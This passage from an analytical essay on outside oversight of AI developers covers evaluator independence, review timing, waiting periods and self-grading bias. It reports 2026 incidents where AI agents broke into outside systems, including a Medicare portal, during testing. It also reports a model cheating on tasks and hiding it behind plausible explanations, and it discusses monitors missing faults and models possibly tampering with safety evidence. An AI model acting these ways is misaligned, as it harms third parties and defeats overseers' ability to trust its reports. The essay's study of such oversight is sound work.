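METR's finances look better than those of an ordinary auditor. According to its *Updates*, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing Anthropic's cooperation wouldn't bankrupt it. It could use some of that money to buy its tokens at the normal price, which would settle one objection. Of the threats in the accountants' code, familiarity and intimidation are bigger problems for METR than self-interest. Gyges's version of the test is somewhat stricter than the written rules, which cover spouses, partners and close relatives but not former housemates. Still, a firm whose staff had many friends at the client would at least have to choose carefully whom it sent.

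METR has been candid about how needing companies' cooperation affected its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several developers, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the project at any time without an announcement, and that it set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

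METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is good evidence that friendship and access haven't silenced it. The November assessment is less clear evidence, because its main finding could have embarrassed Anthropic but also supported Amodei's argument in September that AI was speeding up its own development and that the industry should slow down. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have been looking for that result.

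### Examiners who work inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison close to dishonest, since bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. American bank examiners can demand a bank's records, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers over Anthropic.

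Even examiners with all these powers can become deferential. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Some of the New York Fed staff Beim's team interviewed believed that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and followed them up less firmly. One described seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Staff were also reluctant to disagree with their superiors, and the search for consensus tended to soften what they reported.

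These recollections came after a disaster, when excessive deference was an obvious explanation. But the examiners had government salaries and a legal right to the records, so pay and fear of losing access can't fully explain their deference. Someone who spends every day among bankers may come to see things as bankers do, much as the agents in Moore's experiment leaned towards their clients even on a flat fee.

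A later dispute at the New York Fed began when Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She lost her job in 2012 and sued, alleging that her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed denied that she lost her job over the finding, and a court dismissed the case on a legal point without deciding whose account was right. An embedded evaluator needs protection from superiors as well as from the company, because superiors may care more about their relationship with the company than about one finding.

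### What rotation, legal powers and guaranteed access would add

Bank regulators usually move the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Rotation limits how deep friendships become, though it wouldn't have helped the employee who saw capture within three weeks. It also wastes knowledge, because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer works. If that takes six weeks, an evaluator who stays for 11 weeks spends more than half the time learning, compared with about 6% for one who stays for two years.

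METR could move people between developers instead of replacing them with beginners. In October, one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A person who has worked at two developers can tell which of Anthropic's practices are unusual. The companies would worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Rotation would also need a cooling-off rule, like the one that makes senior bank examiners in the United States wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

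Legal powers would let an evaluator ask for a document that might embarrass the company without first weighing the risk to their relationship, but the public would not necessarily learn more. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential by law, and the public relies on regulators to act on them. METR has no power to act, so it relies on publishing. Heavy redaction weakens its only way to pressure the company, and there is no official with a bank regulator's powers to act on the redacted evidence.

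Someone with authority could read the full version instead, as government officials would under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could do something similar without a law by sending METR's unredacted assessments to its Long-Term Benefit Trust and letting the trustees settle disputes over redactions. The trustees own no shares, so they would probably keep a sentence that embarrassed the company but didn't help a competitor.

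Guaranteed access is the easiest of these protections to provide. A contract could give METR two years inside Anthropic, list the systems and records it may see, and let it approach any employee directly. Anthropic could end the arrangement early only with the trustees' consent, and if METR had to leave, both sides would have to say so publicly. METR would then have less reason to save its objections for the disputes that matter most.

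None of this would make the work quick. METR's judgment on the models Anthropic had on 15 July became public on 5 November, and by then the company had released a newer model.

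## Can a check take effect before a model is used internally?

METR published its judgment on Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date the judgment covered. If METR had found the models dangerous, it could have warned the public and perhaps persuaded Anthropic to restrict them, but it couldn't have reversed anything the models had already done.

### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even if the damage was small, Australian officials couldn't check for it until September.

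Several other models reached outside systems that year.

| What happened | When | When the public or the victim heard |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test | July | Before the end of July |
| Claude models entered the systems of three outside companies during tests | Months before Anthropic noticed | 30 July |
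| Anthropic found a fourth case of the same kind | Before Anthropic's second search | By 10 September |

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner built all four tests in which Claude models got out of their test environments. Mascellino notes that Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model got out of its test environment.

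Most of these models were being tested, so a rule that applies only when a company puts a model to work would have taken effect too late. In the three cases from July, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The Monday company's lead tester wants four more weeks of testing, which would also carry some risk. A check would therefore have to take effect before the model first gets tools or a network connection, even for a test.

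This risk remains when outsiders run the tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An outsider could have found the security problem in advance by checking whether the test environment was connected to the internet. The two faults in the models are harder to find in advance, though Anthropic had described both in earlier publications.

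### How long Anthropic's reviewers get

Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for outside review, but the review normally starts after two executives have approved the risk report. When the company commissions a full review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The procedure doesn't require the company to hold back a model during the review. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report, and that it may require this later.

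Reviews have often taken longer than 30 days. METR (2026) took 29 days to review Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its study of AI agents inside four developers covered the period up to 16 March and appeared 64 days later, on 19 May. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. Anthropic's policy didn't require those two reviews, so METR missed no deadline, but their timing suggests that 30 days is tight for a careful review.

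The report is also somewhat out of date when it appears. It describes the company's models as of a date that can be up to 30 days before publication, and in August Anthropic took nearly the full 30 days.

If the Monday company followed these rules, it might start 300 copies of its model, each doing 100 tasks a day. Suppose the next risk report reaches the board 90 days later and the company commissions an outside review.

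| Days after the start | What happens | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copies start work | 0 |
| 1 | The directors and trustees hear about it | 30,000 |
| 30 | The company must publish an analysis, if it decided on Monday that the model was much riskier than earlier ones | 900,000 |
| 90 | The board and trustees receive the risk report | 2.7 million |
| 97 | The outside reviewers receive it | 2.9 million |
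| 127 | The reviewers' comments are due | 3.8 million |

If the company decides that the model isn't much riskier than earlier ones, it doesn't have to publish the analysis on day 30 or cover the model in the report on day 90. If the company takes a month to decide, the 30 days start after that month.

By day 127 the model may also have helped build its successor. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that Anthropic's researchers were already using the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering when the August report appeared.

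### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with advanced models, and all of them are weaker on internal use than on public release.

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | None |
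| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same | None |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Placing the model on the European market | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time of release, with up to 15 business days' grace in some cases | None that clearly applies. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

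California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a certain size. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The law therefore requires a review before extensive internal use, but it lets the company do the whole review itself. The state receives a summary afterwards, which the public cannot see.

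The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's code is voluntary, although the AI Act it is based on is binding. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Act's duties generally depend on placing a model on the market, so a model kept inside the company may not be covered.

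The rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines probably would not have brought faster news of the Medicare break-in. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in involved another country's health portal and had minor effects, so it probably doesn't qualify.

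Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further and require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. According to The Decoder, the reports would come at least every six months and an agency could block risky models. A developer could start using a model internally months before the next report, so a check before internal use would depend mainly on the agency's power to block.

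### Testing before a public launch

Some outside testing already happens before public launches. Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. The institute can report problems but can't veto a launch.

Private evaluators do similar work. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic staff member. METR called its assessment preliminary.

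Ten business days isn't long, but METR finished its review before the model's public release. Outsiders could also review a model before the company starts using it internally. At present, though, they don't know in advance when internal use will begin, and the company has no reason to wait for them.

The government can sometimes stop a model quickly without any of these arrangements. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. The order shows that officials can act within days, but it is a poor model for judging safety because, without a specific explanation, the company can't tell what to fix and other developers can't learn from it.

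### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei proposed moving the checks to the start of internal use. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

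Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that time, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to prevent AI models from building their successors, one after another, faster than people can understand them.

Anthropic has started a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause keeps new models away from people who might misuse them, but it doesn't stop staff from using them. If anything, it makes checks on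 internal use more important, because the capability gap between the company's internal models and those outsiders can examine will grow.

Under the 14-day rule, the copies in Monday's plan couldn't have helped train the next model or run experiments for it, but they could still have done safety research or written software for other purposes. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and no outsider has to examine the model during the two weeks or approve its use when they end. The wait only creates time for a check, but it would become one if reviewers received the company's assessment on the first day and someone without a stake in the decision could extend the wait.

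These waiting periods are at least realistic for outside evaluators. A 14-day wait contains exactly ten business days, enough for METR to finish an evaluation like the one of Mythos 5.1. METR's more thorough study of Anthropic's research took 78 days, so it would need the 90-day wait rather than the 60-day one.

### What a wait costs

The amount of research a company loses by waiting to use a model depends on how much the model speeds up its work. If a model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait loses three and a half days of research at the old pace, and a 90-day wait loses about 22 days. If a later model doubles the pace, a 90-day wait loses 90 days. Waiting therefore loses the most research with the models that speed it up most, which are also the ones that most need checking. A company that can easily accept a 14-day wait now may find it much harder in a year.

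Delay also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that applied to all of them would remove most of this disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign ones. David Sacks has objected that government approval would create "long queues" of models and handicap the United States against China.

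A reply in Fortune (2026) pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety rules kill competition, but restaurants don't have to wait for permission each time they change a recipe. The six-month delays at England's building regulator are better evidence, and they support Sacks. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

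Other critics think the waits are far too short. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how much each measure would delay two milestones if developers applied it throughout the coming acceleration.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

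These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. By contrast, the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland supports the waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risks very small will take years of slower development and an agreement with China.

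Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the offer of 14 days amounts to slowing to 85. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total.

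Häggström and Lifland consider whether a wait gives the world enough time to prepare. Two weeks is very little time for that, but it may be enough for a smaller task, such as finding out that most of the test results come from an old version of the model.

### What happens if nobody answers

A rule that makes a developer wait for a check must also specify what happens if time runs out before the checker decides. The developer may either start using the model (approval by default) or have to keep it off until someone approves it (prohibition by default). The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA for slipping from prohibition by default into approval by default.

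Anthropic has also moved in that direction, but openly. In February it dropped its pause commitment, which GovAI traces to the first version of its policy and which made stopping the default. The current policy keeps something similar for one situation. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will rarely have such evidence, because its competitors are only a few months behind.

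Prohibition by default is safer when the checker is competent and reasonably quick. If the checker is overloaded, harmless models wait for months, and the company will press for exemptions. Approval by default avoids queues, but it lets dangerous models through when an overloaded checker doesn't review them in time. The FAA office with 24 engineers for all of Boeing might have approved many unsafe designs this way.

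American drug law has a useful compromise. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must send its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days. The trial can then go ahead if the agency hasn't objected and an ethics board has approved it. The agency can still halt the trial later. Similarly, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

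An AI developer could send a notice and its safety assessment to an outside checker on the day training ends. If the model is a modest upgrade, the developer could start using it internally after 14 days unless someone objected. If the model might automate research or hack well-defended networks, the developer would have to wait for the checker's explicit approval. The developer shouldn't be the only one to sort models into these two groups, since it would have an obvious reason to call everything a modest upgrade. A model could be put in the stricter group automatically if its test scores rose by more than an agreed amount.

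### Starting with less access

The company could give the model some access on Monday and make the later stages of access depend on the outside opinion.

The stages in the committee's stopping rule for Monday's model differed mainly in the number of copies. Limiting copies limits how much harm can build up over time, but a single agent was enough to break into the Medicare portal. What each copy can reach probably matters more. A first stage could confine the model to a sealed system with no internet connection and no influence over the training of other models, and staff would read its code before using it. In a second stage, the model could work on the company's ordinary software. It could help build its successor only in a third stage. The outside checker would get two weeks before the second stage and perhaps two months before the third.

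The controls can change along with the stages. Anthropic's August risk report covers two kinds of controls on internal use: those that block an action before it takes effect, such as sealed environments and reviews of code changes, and reviews of the model's work afterwards. Blocking slows work down, so a company will want to rely more on later review as it comes to trust a model. An outsider could confirm that the trust is justified before the company removes the blocking controls.

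Staging has two weaknesses. The first stage depends on isolating the model, and Anthropic's partner thought its test environments were sealed when they were connected to the internet. Someone should therefore test the isolation before the model arrives. The second weakness is that once several teams depend on the model, the people who want the next stage will outnumber those who want to wait. Writing down the conditions for each stage in advance would help, as it does in drug trials.

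### The people who know on Friday

Outsiders will always be somewhat behind, so only employees can check a decision as fast as the company makes it. The lead tester, for example, already knows on Friday afternoon that the results are three weeks old, and could tell a director or a regulator that evening.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and the company may not retaliate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

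The tester would probably count as a protected employee, but the complaint might not qualify, because old test results don't prove a specific danger. The tester would have a stronger case if the company's published framework promised tests of the final version, since breaking that promise would break the law. A precise framework therefore protects employees better than a vague one. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might have no protection under this law.

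Anthropic's reporting system is open to all staff, who can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports and hears promptly about any that prove correct and involve a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy.

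None of these channels would delay internal use of the model, though. The company promises to investigate "promptly", but a monthly update or a quarterly summary would come too late to affect a decision made over a weekend, and the company can start using the model while the investigation continues.

Federal rules adopted after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010 go further. They require offshore oil companies to let anyone working on a rig stop a job that they believe is an imminent danger, and work resumes only after the person in charge has dealt with it. Workers may still hesitate to use this power, for the same reasons that Boeing's certifying staff stayed quiet. But when someone does speak up, the work stops before people argue about whether it is safe.

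A developer could give its safety testers the same power over a new model and require a trustee to hear a tester's objection within three days. If the model makes research 25% faster and the tester turned out to be wrong, the company would lose less than one day's work from the delay.

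## When the model helps assess itself

A tester with the authority to stop the work still has to notice that something is wrong, and testers now get much of their evidence from AI models. Suppose that at the Monday company, the new model's direct predecessor wrote most of the test code, graded the new model's answers and drafted the summary that the lead tester read on Friday. The two models were trained on much of the same data.

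Engineers, courts, doctors and accountants wrote their conflict-of-interest rules for people who have a stake in a decision or took part in the work. None of those rules covers a product that helps to certify itself, which no aircraft or drug has done.

### Where a model enters the assessment

| What the model does | How a mistake can enter |
|---|---|
| Writes test code | The code measures the wrong thing or skips the cases in which the new model would fail |
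| Plays a user or an attacker | It tries only familiar tricks |
| Grades answers | It accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one |
| Reads records of the new model at work | It misses a harmful action or dismisses it as a false alarm |
| Summarises the results | It leaves out an awkward result or describes it too kindly |

Most failures when a model helps assess itself would be ordinary errors. A model that misunderstands a security setting will write code with that flaw, and will probably miss the same flaw when it grades someone else's code. This is the same self-review problem that arises when an engineer tests her own safety filter. But a model might also tamper with the evidence. Anthropic's scaling policy lists this among the dangers of models used heavily inside AI companies, where they could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the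 evidence about whether those successors are safe.

A model's summary of its own work can mislead even a reviewer who is looking for problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tasks that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 chances to cheat. An automatic grader marked some of the solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer reading showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and that the grader was right. The experiment took a couple of days, and its results are tentative.

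### What developers disclose

Anthropic has disclosed much about how it uses Claude to check Claude. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the August risk report, monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 read records of internal use. Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes, and a Mythos model checks whether training tasks might reward power-seeking. The monitors raise far too many alarms for people to read, so a second stage filters them. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 records a week.

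Models also carry out investigations. After Anthropic found that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search all 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's teams or from people probing for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful ones the model missed. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Even if all 3,000 transcripts in a sample were harmless, that would show only that the rate of harmful ones is probably below 1 in 1,000, so there could still be as many as 133,000.

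Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft of the report's section on misalignment, which was partly about Mythos 5. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review first acknowledged the conflict of interest, then described the section as largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. The review also noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and criticized Anthropic for redacting an informative incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without first reworking the section.

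METR's two reviews of the same risk report came out more than two months after it, whereas a 24-minute review could be ready well before Monday. A model's criticism is useful whatever produced it, because people can check it against the record. Its praise is much harder to check, since a model with the same blind spots as the people who wrote the report would also have found the report largely faithful.

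OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 described a model that graded answers for factual errors and agreed with human reviewers about 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch errors the reviewers had missed. That may well be true, but it leaves the developer to decide when to trust its own grader over human reviewers.

Once AI can automate research, models may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be good at deception. Anthropic's policy recommends that analyses of threats from AI then meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether models have manipulated much of the key evidence. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. In November the company decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for automated research.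 Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, argued that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument becomes weaker as models become more reliable.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Researchers noticed early that language models seemed to prefer their own writing. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models and people choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and the first Claude's was about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias.

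A small early experiment, *An Idea on How LLMs Can Show Self-Serving Bias*, changed only the label on an answer. When one of two answers was labelled "Your Answer", GPT-4 switched to that answer in 16% of cases and away from it in 1%. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

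A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used mathematics, general knowledge and coding questions with known answers to separate the two explanations. Much of the favouritism was justified, because strong models often gave the best answer. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to stick with its answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises another objection. A model that got a hard question wrong probably can't recognise the right answer either, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The researchers reproduced four well-known studies and looked at how the same models voted when neither answer was their own. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported results were no longer statistically significant, though some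 bias remained.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own work when grading medical conversations and programming solutions against checklists. Models may score text higher because it looks familiar, so the researchers compared outputs that a judge found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still favoured their own programming work by a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no favouritism. For medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03.

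*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is one place. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and it favoured answers from its own family by about the same amount. The judges weren't told which model had written which answer. Telling them reduced the bias by only about 8%.

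*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures, in seven languages, how much more a judge model prefers a related model's answers than people do. It then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. If a judge is 9 points more favourable than people and the control judges are 4 points more favourable, the self-preference is 5 points. Most pairs of related models showed some self-preference.

The evidence therefore supports a real but uneven bias, probably smaller than the early studies suggested. For safety testing, it may not matter much whether a model favours its own answer or merely fails to see what is wrong with it, because a faulty answer passes either way. But the two problems have different remedies. Hiding the author's name is meant to prevent favouritism, though it did little in the medical study. If the model can't see its own errors, the remedy is a grader that makes different mistakes from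 the model that wrote the answer.

Models that monitor coding work also miss more faults when the code appears as their own output earlier in the same conversation. In one set of tests, a monitor rated sound code above faulty code 99% of the time when another model had written it, but 89% of the time when the monitor had written it. Just telling the monitor that the code was its own did not have this effect. Starting the monitor in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution.

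These results cast some doubt on how Anthropic tests for self-preference. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already included such tests in 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Section 4b*, the company told models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether they scored it higher. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview added less than 0.2 points out of 10. That is mildly reassuring, since Opus 4.6 is one of the monitors. But a model can favour its family's work even when the work is unlabelled, so a test that only adds a label could miss most of the bias.

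### Replacing the grader

A court replaces a judge who steps aside, and a developer could likewise replace a grader that is too close to the new model. An older model is the easiest substitute. The new model didn't exist when the older one was trained, so it can't have tampered with that training. But the older model may belong to the same family as the new one, and if it is weaker, it may not understand what the new one is doing.

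OpenAI and Anthropic tried using a more distant assessor in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and both published at the same time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. Claude models were more cautious but regularly flattered users. Anthropic's favorable finding on o3 suggests that the company wasn't trying to embarrass a rival.

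A competitor still has a conflict of interest. It may win customers if the other company's model looks dangerous, or it may be lenient because the other company is testing its models in return. It can also learn things that help it build its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access with relaxed filters, and Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked this access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute had nothing to do with the tests. The exercise covered only models that were already public, and few companies would give a competitor a model they intend to keep for themselves.

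The Monday company could use the competitor's model as a grader without involving the competitor's staff. Sending it the transcripts might reveal secrets, but the company could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

People are the other obvious substitute. They can't read everything, and, as peralice found, they may believe the model's account of its own work. Their time is probably best spent checking a random sample of the grader's decisions, including those where it found no problem.

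### Different names, similar mistakes

A judge model from another company may not be fully independent of the model it assesses. The two may have learned from many of the same web pages, and the judge may even have trained on outputs from the other company's models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

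The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. A developer that switches to the best available outside grader may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

Judges share preferences as well as errors. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve judges preferred longer answers more than people did. Replacing one of those ten with another would not remove the bias, and a new model that wrote longer answers could get better ratings from all ten without being any safer.

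A company can measure how independent two graders are by having both grade transcripts in which it has planted flaws. Suppose each grader misses 20 of 200 flawed transcripts. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about two transcripts would get past both (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 12 get past both, the second grader has caught only eight of the 20 that the first missed.

Methods that work in different ways usually share fewer mistakes than two language models do. A short program can check whether a test environment has an internet connection, and researchers can look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity instead of its words. But models are used in this work too. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should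 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share with a high score was 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5. It describes the judge as a model, so someone has to check the judge as well.

The lead tester has no time to build any of this by Monday, but on Friday evening the tester and a colleague could read 50 answers picked at random from those the previous model passed, without looking at the model's comments. If all 50 deserved to pass, the share of wrongly passed answers is probably below 6%. If one of them is dangerous, the tester will have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.
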